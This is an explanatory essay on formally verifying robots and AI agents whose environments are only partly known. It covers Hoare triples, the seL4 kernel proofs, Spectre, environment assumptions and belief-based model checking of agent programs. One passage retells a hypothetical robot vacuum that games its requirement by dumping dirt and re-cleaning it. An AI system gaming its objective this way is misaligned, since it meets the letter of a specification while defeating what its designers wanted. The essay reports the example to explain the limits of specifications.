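# Verifying AI systems that act in partly known environments

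## What a proof about ordinary software rests on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as a precise statement requires. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use it. Robots, driverless cars and other AI systems that act in the physical world are harder to verify. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) attributes the difficulty to the environment these systems work in. Engineers judge conventional software against a "fixed and known machine model", but a robot's designer knows its environment only in part at best, so any guarantee about the robot rests on assumptions about that environment. Proofs about conventional software also rest on an assumption, but a much smaller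 one, so they are a good place to see what such assumptions do.

Conventional software here means a program whose instructions people write and whose correctness they judge against a stated machine or language. A claim that such a program is correct has three parts: the program, a specification (a precise statement of what the program must or must not do) and a machine model (a written account of what each instruction does). Wing gives the usual shorthand, M ⊨ P ("M satisfies P"), where M is the program and P is the required property. When the program interacts with an environment, verifiers often add a description of that environment, E, and write E, M ⊨ P. The machine model has no separate symbol because M includes it; a program text has no meaning until something fixes what its instructions do.

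### One line of code

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for such claims. A Hoare triple, {P} Q {R} in today's form, means that if condition P is true before program Q runs, and Q finishes, then condition R is true afterwards. A very small example:

{x ≥ 0}  x := x + 1  {x ≥ 1}

The proof takes two steps. The first uses Hoare's axiom of assignment, which says that for a condition to be true of x after the assignment, it must be true beforehand of the expression on the right-hand side. Replacing x by x + 1 in the condition x ≥ 1 gives x + 1 ≥ 1. The second step is arithmetic. If x is at least 0, then x + 1 is at least 1, and this holds for every integer x.

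If the line runs on a machine that stores integers in 32 bits, the largest value x can hold is 2,147,483,647. On most processors, adding 1 to that value wraps round to −2,147,483,648, so x ≥ 0 is true before the line runs but x ≥ 1 is false afterwards. The proof is valid, but its second step uses a fact about mathematical integers that does not hold for the machine's integers. The proof is about a model of the machine that this machine does not fit.

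Hoare knew this and described three ways in which a computer might treat a result too large to store. If the operation has no result and the program never completes, the triple holds because it covers only runs that finish. If the result stays at the largest number the machine can store, the triple is also true. If the number wraps round, the triple is false. The same program can therefore meet the same specification under one machine model and fail it under another. Hoare advised listing any such machine-dependent fact among the conditions of use. Here, tightening the first condition to 0 ≤ x < 2,147,483,647 makes the triple hold on the 32-bit machine too.

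Because of the words "and Q finishes", a Hoare triple doesn't establish that a program stops, which needs a separate proof. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, keeping a quotient q and a remainder r. The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that every pass through the loop preserves, in this case x = r + y × q. If y is 0, the loop runs for ever, but the triple that Hoare proved is still true.

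### Testing, model checking and theorem proving

Triples suit programs that compute something and stop. An operating system or a controller should keep running, so its specification has to cover the whole run. Temporal logic has two operators for this. "Always p" means that p holds at every moment of the run, and "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later moment. The operators can be combined, as in "always, if a program asks for the printer, it eventually gets the printer". A finite recording of a run can disprove "always p" by showing a moment when p is false, but it can't disprove "eventually p", because p might still become true later.

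Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Its advantage over the other methods is that a test on the finished product uses the real compiler and the real chip, so an error in a model of the machine cannot affect the result. Testing's weakness is that it usually covers only some of the possible inputs. Exactly one of the roughly two billion non-negative inputs to the line above causes a failure, and a tester who picks inputs at random will almost certainly miss it. Trying every input is feasible for one 32-bit number, but for two it would take more than 580 years at a billion tests a second.

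Model checking automatically examines every reachable state of a model or program. Suppose that programs A and B both need locks 1 and 2, and that A takes lock 1 first while B takes lock 2 first. A model checker tries every possible interleaving of their steps and finds the one where A holds lock 1, B holds lock 2 and both wait forever. It then prints that sequence of steps as a counterexample, which is often the most useful thing a verification tool produces. However, every extra bit of memory can double the number of states, and a program with only 300 bits may have more states than the observable universe has atoms. Good encodings let a checker handle many states at once, but as programs grow, the number of states usually still becomes too large to check.

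Theorem proving derives the guarantee through logical steps that a computer checks. The proofs work like the two-step proof above but are usually far longer. They can cover infinitely many cases because they use conditions instead of listing states. People have to find the invariants and guide the proof, which has traditionally made theorem proving slow and expensive.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undo every protection built on top of it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that the 8,700 lines of C code in a small kernel called seL4 follow an abstract specification.

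Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification covers what each operation does, the executable specification covers how, and the C code is what gets compiled. They proved refinement between neighbouring levels, meaning that every step the lower level can take matches a step the upper level permits. For example, the abstract specification allows the scheduler, which chooses the program to run next, to pick any program that is ready, or none. This is called nondeterminism, because the specification lists what may happen without specifying which will happen or how likely each case is. The executable specification narrows the choice to taking turns by priority. Refinement holds because this rule never picks anything outside the permitted set. Klein and colleagues constrained the programs running on top of the kernel even less, leaving them free to do anything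 to the memory open to them. The proof therefore covers malicious programs without anyone having to predict what they will try.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never uses an invalid pointer and always returns from a call. The abstract specification mostly uses 32-bit machine words instead of natural numbers, so it models the wrap-round that broke the one-line example. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two. Early use of the kernel exposed 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and verification found another 144.

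Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful implementation of a bad specification is still bad. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues more generally that most assurance methods compare code with its specification, and few examine whether the system is fit for its purpose.

Klein and colleagues assumed the correctness of the C compiler, some 600 lines of hand-written assembly code, the hardware (including the management of its caches) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The compiler was by far the largest of these, at hundreds of thousands of lines. It is also the one that no longer has to be trusted, at least on some processors, because an automatic tool now proves that the compiled binary has the same meaning as the C code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, this covers ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V chips. The project once verified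 the design of an earlier version of the start-up code, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists those 1,200 lines, and no configuration in seL4's *Verified Configurations* includes the kernel's start-up at boot. *What the Proofs Assume* also lists the assumption that devices that write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.

Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of the proof work, completed two large proofs this year that extend the guarantees. In June it proved that the version of seL4 that shares processor time between critical and less critical tasks is correct on RISC-V. In August it proved that seL4 on 64-bit Arm chips stops programs from learning information without authorisation. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that, as of March, the proofs applied only to a single processor core, with work on several cores under way. Heiser also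 reports that the carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in production electric cars since 2024. A verified kernel in a car keeps a fault in one program from corrupting another, but the proofs don't cover whether the car brakes for a cyclist.

### When the machine model is wrong

If a program reads item i of a list only after checking that i is within the list, a proof in Hoare's style shows that the program never reads beyond the end. But *Spectre Attacks* (2018) described how to make real processors read beyond the end despite the check.

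Modern processors predict the outcome of a slow check, continue before it finishes and roll back if the prediction was wrong, a technique called speculative execution. The rollback erases every effect that the program can see. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences, explains that it does not restore the data cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker first supplies valid values of i until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then supplies one far out of range. The processor reads a secret byte from beyond the list and uses it to choose the address of a second read, which loads the memory at that address into the cache. The check then fails and the processor discards the work. The attacker times a series of reads, and the fast one reveals the secret byte.

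The proof about the program is still valid for its model, in which discarded instructions leave no trace. Many security methods had assumed that the processor "will faithfully execute software, including its safety checks" (*Spectre Attacks*). One was proof-carrying code, which ships a program with a proof that it is safe. The attack reveals memory but cannot alter it, so timing leaks of this kind do not invalidate seL4's correctness proof. They limit only its confidentiality proof, which the seL4 project acknowledges does not cover timing channels.

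Adding speculation to the model helps, but only partly. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi (2019) built such a model at Google and proved one software defence correct within it. They still concluded that no known software defence was comprehensive on the hardware available at the time, because the leaks come from the optimisations that make processors fast. Google's Chrome browser stopped relying on the programming language to isolate secrets and moved to separate processes.

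Most gaps are more mundane. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems in which several computers keep shared data consistent, each with a machine-checked proof, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. A server in one system was written as if the network delivered each message only once, but its protocol can deliver duplicates, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data with old. Another crashed when a list grew too long for the memory set aside for it, which is another case of the 32-bit problem. One build tool reported success for any program if the prover had crashed.

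Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the intricate part that the proofs covered. Four widely used systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. The researchers warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are larger and do much more. The location of the bugs is still informative, because those in the verified systems cluster outside the parts that were proved.

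Engineers can usually close gaps like these because people built the machine, and built it to a written standard. When a model turns out to be wrong, engineers can consult the standard, and if it doesn't cover the case, its owners can extend it. The duplicate messages, for instance, are documented network behaviour, and numbering each message would let a server discard repeats. Heiser reports that the instruction sets of Arm and RISC-V processors now have formal specifications, and seL4's binary proofs connect to them, although nobody has proved that the chips themselves conform.

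The other reason is that the interface between program and machine is narrow. In 2009 seL4's model of the hardware consisted of sixteen functions, such as clearing a cache or masking an interrupt, and Klein and colleagues assumed as little as they could about each. For the function that reads the cause of a memory fault, they assumed only that it leaves memory unchanged. The faulty layers that Fonseca and colleagues examined were typically a few hundred lines long, short enough to test thoroughly. The researchers' own test tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

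Spectre has been the persistent exception. Instruction-set standards deliberately leave out timing, so a chip could follow its standard exactly and still leak information. To close that gap, hardware and software designers would have to agree on what a processor may reveal, and probably accept some loss of speed. No such agreement can rule out physical faults. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the machine may no longer behave as the proof assumes.

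## How acting in a partly known environment changes the problem

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along city pavements at 1.5 metres per second. Its sensors detect any obstacle within 2 metres. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it by at least 1.5 metres per second every second. The robot travels 0.3 metres before the brakes respond and at most another 0.75 metres while braking, so it stops within 1.05 metres and never touches a stationary obstacle.

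A theorem prover can confirm the arithmetic, and methods like those used on seL4 can show that the braking code does what its designers intended on the robot's processor. But neither proof establishes how much grip the robot will have on the pavement. On wet leaves, the brakes may slow it by only 0.5 metres per second each second. It would then need 2.55 metres to stop, and it would hit the obstacle at about half its original speed even if the code worked as specified.

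### Assumptions and requirements

According to Russell and colleagues, a theorem about such a system has the general form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For the delivery robot, φ contains the figures for grip and sensing and the assumption that obstacles stand still, and ψ is that the robot never touches an obstacle. Wet leaves make φ false. The theorem is still true, but it then gives no information about what the robot will do.

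A verified system can still behave badly in two ways: φ may be false, or ψ may turn out not to be what people want. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This meets the requirement perfectly, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. The delivery robot's ψ has a similar flaw, because the robot can avoid touching obstacles by never leaving the shop.

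Sometimes a false φ makes a sensible ψ harmful. Suppose ψ requires the delivery robot to stop for any obstacle and wait until the way is clear, and φ includes the condition that no cars use the robot's route. Roadworks then divert the robot onto the road, where it meets a traffic cone and waits in front of oncoming cars. Waiting satisfies ψ and would have been the right thing to do on the pavement.

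Engineers can partly check the environmental assumptions φ by taking measurements, but they have no similar way to check whether the requirements ψ describe desirable behaviour. Russell and colleagues point out that nobody has defined "desirable" mathematically, so nobody can prove that satisfying ψ leads to desirable behaviour. Such a definition would itself be a specification, so the same doubt would apply to it.

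An ambiguous phrase in a requirement can lead to an accident. Shaw retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer had to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The system engineers meant temperatures and pressures, but the programmers thought they meant settings such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, so the computer left it open and the reactor overheated.

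### What the designers may not know

How much anyone should trust φ depends on what is unknown. The easiest unknown to handle is a quantity, such as the grip of the pavement or the weight of a parcel. Engineers can measure braking on dry stone, wet stone and leaves, take the worst result and subtract a margin. They can also enforce some bounds, for example by using a scale in the shop to reject heavy parcels. If the braking tests leave out ice, φ has to exclude icy days, and someone has to keep the robot indoors on those days.

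Engineers have to estimate the probability of an event, such as a person stepping out of a doorway into the robot's path, by counting how often it happens. They can record a street with a camera and use statistical methods to bound the error in the estimate, but the bound applies only to streets and seasons like those in the recording. Counting also works worst for very rare events, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

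People and other machines are harder to describe because they react to the robot. Designers can bound a person's running speed but not their intentions. They also can't tell how people will behave around the robot just by watching the street before it arrives. For example, children who learn that the robot always stops may start jumping in front of it for fun. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) argues that for software in general, a description of the environment has to cover how it will be once the machine is running, and that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

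The link between sensor data and the world may also be uncertain. Designers of a lift can state this link exactly. In Jackson's example, a sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below a floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. No comparable rule connects the pixels of the delivery robot's camera with whether a pedestrian is present. The robot relies on a perception component, the part (usually a neural network) that turns sensor data into statements about the environment. Its designers can measure how often that component misses people in a set of test images, but the error rate may not be the same on the street, where conditions may differ from those in the images.

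Even a simple link can be wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. As Jackson explains, the indicator showed whether current was reaching the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position.

Nobody can measure or bound a variable that nobody has thought of. Shaw describes a visit to a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. The company had less control than it expected after the move, because experienced operators had been noticing trouble from new smells or changes in sound as they walked around the plant. Smells weren't on the list of things to monitor. The delivery robot's designers might similarly forget that low winter sun can dazzle a camera, or that cafés put out tables in May. Trials and incident reports will add variables to their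 list, but can't show that it is complete.

### Does system S in environment E satisfy Φ?

Verification tools need a mathematical model of the environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a process with the same three parts as Wing's E, M ⊨ P: a model of the system, S, a model of the environment, E, and the property to verify, Φ (which Russell and colleagues write as ψ). The tool returns yes or no, depending on whether S satisfies Φ in E.

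Verifiers of conventional software often don't know the environment either. Seshia and colleagues mention device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. A driver has a well-defined interface with its environment, and verifiers can usually model the environment nondeterministically, within stated constraints. Such a model typically allows behavior that the real environment can't produce, which does no harm if the proof still succeeds, as seL4's did.

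Seshia and colleagues argue that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that E, the environment model, should contain for a driverless car in rush-hour traffic. Even if engineers can list them, a nondeterministic E is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless.

For example, suppose Φ requires the delivery robot to stop before it touches anyone, and people can move towards it. If E allows them to approach at up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot can satisfy Φ at any speed up to about 1.1 metres per second. If E allows a sprint of 8 metres per second, the limit falls to about 7 centimetres per second, because the runner covers most of the 2 metres before the brakes respond. If E also includes people who step out from behind a parked van right beside the robot, no speed above zero is safe. Each of these counterexamples is physically possible,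 but most are very unlikely.

A permissive environment model E probably fits the street, but few useful robots satisfy the specification Φ in it. Restricting E makes the proof possible, but also makes the street more likely to violate the model's assumptions.

One compromise is a probabilistic model of how people usually move. Seshia and colleagues warn that a model of people learned from data depends on the quality and amount of the data, and sometimes on features the modellers chose by hand. Its probabilities are also uncertain, so they want E to include that uncertainty and the verification to account for it.

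The specification, Φ, can also be a problem. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a component that distinguishes humans from other objects. They suggest specifying the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement is easy to write mathematically. But to prove that the vehicle meets it, engineers still have to assume something about how well the component detects objects, so much of the difficulty moves from the requirement to the assumptions. Seshia and colleagues would like verification methods that derive those assumptions from the system, in a form the system can monitor while it runs.

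### From the model to the world

When a tool answers "yes", it has established a fact about models. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a rule for when this becomes a fact about a machine on a street. They distinguish the real system w, the environment e in which it operates, the model m, and the materials x that engineers used during design, such as training data and calibration records. Their rule is:

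(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here u stands for w, e, m and x together. If the model and the design materials satisfy the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumption A holds for u, then the real system in its real environment satisfies the operational guarantee G.

For the delivery robot, m is the stopping-distance calculation, x is the record of braking tests, and Ĝ is the result that the modelled robot stops within 1.05 metres. A includes the condition that the robot's tyres grip today's pavement at least as well as they gripped the test surfaces. This condition is about how well the tests match the street, which is easy to overlook when φ is only a statement about the environment. Li and colleagues give the example of assuming no distribution shift, meaning that the data the system receives in use follow the same pattern as the data its engineers used to build it. They also require every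 assumption to be falsifiable, which rules out assuming that "the environment behaves reasonably".

The rule works only if A lists every assumption needed to apply a result about the model to the world. The rule provides no way to check that A is complete, so an overlooked variable can break the guarantee even when every listed assumption holds.

Li and colleagues also surveyed the assumptions that researchers state. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, dated 2014 to 2024, on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They gave each assumption one or more tags, 637 in all. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the tags, mostly for assumptions about the chosen mathematical description or how closely it fits the real system. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5%. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share for safety guarantees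 than for performance guarantees, even though a well-designed controller can cause a collision if perception misses an obstacle. Many safety guarantees also held only from stated starting conditions. For example, a proof about the delivery robot might apply only if it starts at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

One paper in the survey states its sensing assumption explicitly. It proves safety provided that no more than a fixed number of measurements are missing from any consecutive run of a given length. An engineer could test that assumption on a real sensor, for instance by checking that a camera never loses more than two frames in any ten consecutive frames.

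The survey's percentages reflect the assumptions that researchers wrote down. The low share for sensing may mean that researchers took good sensors for granted, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits may have kept some assumptions out and that they may have counted others under their broad tag for abstraction. Their selection probably favours work on modelling and verification over work on perception. They also excluded research on interaction between people and these systems, so the rarity of assumptions about human behaviour in their sample is weak evidence of how common such assumptions are in the field.

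Another limitation of counting assumptions is that it treats them all alike. A guarantee may rest on nine assumptions about equations and one about a camera, and the one about the camera may be by far the most likely to fail. Li and colleagues did not test whether any of the assumptions were true of deployed systems. Their results do support the narrower conclusion that published proofs often leave out how good the sensors have to be, which matters to anyone who wants to use one.

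### Is the difference only one of degree?

Conventional software also controls lifts, aircraft and chemical plants, so one could object that Russell and colleagues have described only a difference of degree. Their theorem form supports this objection, because requirements engineers were using nearly the same one in the 1990s. Jackson writes it as E, S ⊢ R, which means that the requirement R follows from a description of the environment, E, together with S, which now stands for the specification of the machine's behaviour.

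Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, apply this approach to a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, but the software can't detect entries. It receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. It can also rely on two facts about the environment: each entry needs its own push beforehand, and nobody can push a locked barrier. If the software locks the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, entries can't exceed payments.

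Both failures that Russell and colleagues describe can happen at this turnstile. If the lock is worn and gives way, E is false. If a visitor climbs over the barrier, the zoo loses money even though E is still true. R is also still true, because Jackson and Zave define an entry as pushing the barrier all the way.

Real accidents show the same pattern. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, cite Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in 1993, killing two people. The software that controlled reverse thrust used wheel speed to determine whether the plane was on the ground, and the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. They also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs.

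The objection also shows that Russell and colleagues make an uneven comparison, judging a program against its machine model but a robot by its effects on the world. The robot's software has a machine model too, and the turnstile also affects the world. When engineers judge the robot and the turnstile by their effects, the guarantees for both rest on assumptions about surroundings that no written standard defines.

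In *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, Lavazza and Morasca (2021) apply Jackson's formula to systems that contain AI and find that these still differ in kind from conventional systems. They argue that for a conventional system, a good expert can in principle describe the relevant part of the environment correctly. They attribute the Ariane 5 rocket disaster to a mistake in such a description, which covered the rocket's possible horizontal speeds inadequately. Developers turn to AI when they can't write a satisfactory description. For example, nobody fully understands how the features of a medical scan relate to the nature of a tumour, so developers train a model on examples and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

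Their claim about conventional systems is too strong. Jackson himself thought that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. But engineers of conventional systems can often limit how much of the environment the system depends on. A lift's shaft lets it move only up and down, and the turnstile's electronics reduce each visitor to a few signals. Jackson notes that engineers design a keyboard's circuits to remove any doubt about whether someone hit a key. A camera on a pavement supplies an exact number for every pixel, but this still leaves doubt about whether a person is ahead, which is what the robot needs to know.

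The objection is therefore right about the form of the guarantee, and for quantities and probabilities the difference is probably one of degree. The delivery robot needs wider bounds and more data than the lift. The difference becomes one of kind when designers can't write down the necessary assumption, either because it concerns what a camera image means or because nobody has thought of the variable. More measurements of the variables already listed won't solve that. Shaw makes a related distinction for generative AI. Software engineers are used to nondeterminism from the physics of embedded systems, but she considers the statistical basis of large language models different in kind and thinks the field hasn't yet learned to manage it.

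This difference doesn't depend on whether a system uses AI. A hand-written controller on the same pavement would face the same unpredictable pedestrians, while a learned controller in a fenced factory cell would encounter few. Engineers can sometimes make the problem easier by changing the surroundings, which Jackson calls environment engineering. A fenced lane would take pedestrians out of the delivery robot's φ, but the robot could then reach far fewer addresses. Where designers can't change the environment, Russell and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to prove a weaker claim, that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has.

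## Verifying decisions against the system's beliefs

To prove that a system acts correctly given its beliefs, verifiers need to be able to look up those beliefs at each moment. Some robots run programs that store them in an explicit list. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) outlines a way to verify such programs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) develops the method in detail and applies it to a rescue robot, a group of satellites and a car's cruise control.

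Dennis and colleagues propose leaving the real world out of the main proof. A conventional safety proof has to establish □¬bad, which means "it is always the case that nothing bad happens", so it needs a model of everything that could cause harm. They replace □¬bad with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes" and the agent is the program that makes the robot's decisions. In words, they say that the agent never believes that something bad happens. Similarly, they prove that the agent eventually believes the robot has reached its goal, rather than that the robot eventually reaches it.

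The formula is slightly stronger than the verbal requirement that the agent "never believes that something bad happens". The formula requires the agent to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no beliefs about danger, perhaps because its sensors have failed, meets the verbal requirement but not the formula. The tool that Dennis and colleagues use can test only whether a simple belief is present or absent, so it checks the weaker version unless the programmer includes a positive belief, such as "it is safe to accelerate".

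### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

These programs are belief-desire-intention agents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described humans as planning agents. Computer scientists later turned his account into a logic and then into programming languages. An agent's beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. All three are ordinary data (a belief is an entry in a list), and the word "belief" doesn't imply that the agent has a mind.

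Dennis and colleagues write their agents in a language called Gwendolen. Each plan in a Gwendolen program has a trigger, a guard (a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan) and a list of things to do. For example, the goal of finishing the search triggers one of the rescue robot's plans. The guard requires the robot to believe there is an unchecked square and to have no belief that a person is in its current square. When the robot uses the plan, it records the current square as empty and moves to the unchecked one.

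The agent makes only the high-level choices. A conventional control system drives the motors, and another layer of software turns measurements into beliefs. On the satellites, for example, if the pressure in a thruster's fuel line falls below a threshold, this layer adds the belief that the thruster is broken. Dennis and colleagues compare the agent to the human pilot or operator it often replaces. They want to know whether the agent would make the same decisions as that person, given the same information.

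### How the method works

Verifiers start by listing every perception that can reach the agent. The rescue robot has only one, whether it can see a person in its current square. For the satellites, Dennis and colleagues took the list from the code that turns measurements into beliefs.

They then run the agent's program in a model checker called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which uses a modified Java virtual machine that can go back to an earlier point and take a different branch. Whenever the program requests perceptions, a small piece of code standing in for the environment chooses some at random. AJPF follows every branch created by these random choices, so the results cover sensors that work, sensors that fail and sensors that contradict each other.

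AJPF checks the program that will run on the robot, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent that might differ from that program. The result still depends on the Gwendolen interpreter, much as seL4's original proof depended on the C compiler.

The AJPF proof covers only the agent's decisions. To reach a conclusion about the world, verifiers write down assumptions about the sensors, motors and surroundings, then combine them with what AJPF has proved, either by hand or using an automatic theorem prover.

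### A robot searching nine squares

In the rescue example, a building has collapsed and a robot searches a 3 by 3 grid for a buried person. It can detect the person only from the same square. AJPF proved two properties of its program:

- If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
- If the robot never believes it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares it eventually believes it is there.

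Both could be true of a robot that drives past the person with a broken sensor. To show that the robot actually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- **Correct sensors:** the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- **Correct movement:** the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- **A stationary person:** the person stays in one square throughout.

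The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the robot never believes it sees the person. AJPF's second result then implies that the robot eventually believes it is in the person's square. Assuming its movement is correct, the robot is in that square, and so is the person, who never moves. Assuming its sensors are correct, the robot must then believe it sees the person, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot believes at some point that it sees the person, and this belief is true because the sensors are assumed correct. An automatic prover confirmed this argument for the 3 by 3 grid.

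If the person can move, the argument fails because the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time. Suppose the robot checks the top left square, records it as empty and moves right. Meanwhile, the person crawls from an unchecked square into the top left one. The robot checks the other eight squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Its sensors and motors worked perfectly, and both of the properties that AJPF proved are still true. The robot went wrong because it relied on an old observation, which was safe only while the person stayed still.

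Taken literally, the movement assumption also requires the robot to move between squares instantly, because in the published program the robot adds the belief that it is in the next square just before it sends the command to move there.

Dennis and colleagues extend the example with a second robot that lifts rubble. They could not prove that this robot eventually believes the person is free, because its sensors might never report that the rubble is clear. They did prove that once it believes a person is at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. Verifiers can therefore prove what a robot will try to do even when they can't prove that it will succeed.

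### Satellites and cruise control

The satellite program was a more realistic test, because its developers had written it without verification in mind. Each satellite had to take its place in a formation and switch to a spare fuel line if one burst. The developers had already tested the program in simulation and on physical hardware, but model checking found cases the program did not handle. In one, a satellite had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that the satellite had repaired broke again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

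They ran the checks on a dual-core laptop. These are some of the results:

| What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no thruster failures, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, if its route planning and movement succeed | 33 | 10 s |
| With failures possible in all three thrusters, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken, if planning succeeds | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
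| With failures possible in one thruster, it eventually believes it is holding its position, if planning, movement and repairs succeed | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A separate lead agent, which assigns the satellites their positions, eventually believes they have formed a line, if every satellite reports that it is in place | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Whenever the lead agent believes the satellites are in a square, it eventually believes they have formed a line, if every satellite reports that it is in place | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

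Much of the checking time comes from supplying every combination of perceptions. The 10-second run involved two yes-or-no perceptions, which allow four combinations each time the satellite acts. The longest run involved eight, which allow up to 256. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove the result about successful repairs for all three thrusters, but the necessary assumptions made the problem too large to check in a reasonable time.

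For the cruise control, they started from a rule for keeping a safe distance that other researchers had verified with a proof about continuous motion. They wrote an agent that follows this rule and tries to drive at the speed limit, keep to the left-hand lane and overtake on the right, as the UK's Highway Code requires. They used AJPF to prove that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front, and changes lane only when it believes that is safe. The single-lane version has four possible perceptions, which give 16 combinations, including one where the driver is braking and accelerating at once. They report no running times for this study.

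Because AJPF is slow, other researchers have translated agent programs into a form that faster model checkers accept. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite a property that took AJPF nine hours to check and another model checker, SPIN, 65 seconds. Their own tool translates programs written in the vGOAL language, and they tried it on a logistics system with three mobile robots. Since a translated model might not match the original program, they also proved that the two are equivalent.

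*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) describes an agent whose program converts automatically into a probabilistic model. A checker can then calculate how likely an outcome is, but only if the designers supply the probability of each perception and the probability that each action succeeds. These probabilities may be hard to get in a partly known environment.

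### A nuclear inspection robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) applied the method to a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. They left the robot's ordinary navigation software unverified and added a small Gwendolen agent that can override it. The agent's only plan is to stop the robot when it believes an obstacle is too close. They used AJPF to prove that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped.

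This is much weaker than the original requirement that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. AJPF can't express time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually". The difference matters because a robot with the brakes of the delivery robot described earlier could stop within 5 centimetres only if it was moving slower than about 0.19 metres per second. The agent's plan also adds the belief "stopped" straight after it sends the stop command, so the property would hold even if the brakes did nothing.

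Other evidence partly fills these gaps. Benjumea and colleagues used a second tool to check a model of the code that passes on speed commands. They proved that, in this model, a stop request always replaces the navigation software's command with zero speed. In laboratory tests, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. In simulation, the navigation software repeatedly took the robot too close to obstacles, even after the researchers had adjusted the software, so the agent was useful. But the agent and the navigation software used the same laser sensor, and a fault in it could disable both. The researchers intend to separate the two systems in a final version. They also note that stopping isn't always safe, for instance if the robot stops next to a hazard.

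The method still seems to be a specialist one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven case studies discussed at a workshop for researchers in this field. The nuclear robot is the only one for which it lists model checking of the actual program.

### Can a verified agent still cause an accident?

Suppose the cruise control's radar misses a lorry. The software reports a safe distance, so the agent accelerates and the car hits the lorry. The agent accelerated only when it believed it was safe, as AJPF had proved. This is an obvious objection to the whole approach, because people care about whether the car crashes, and the proof covers only how the agent acts on its beliefs.

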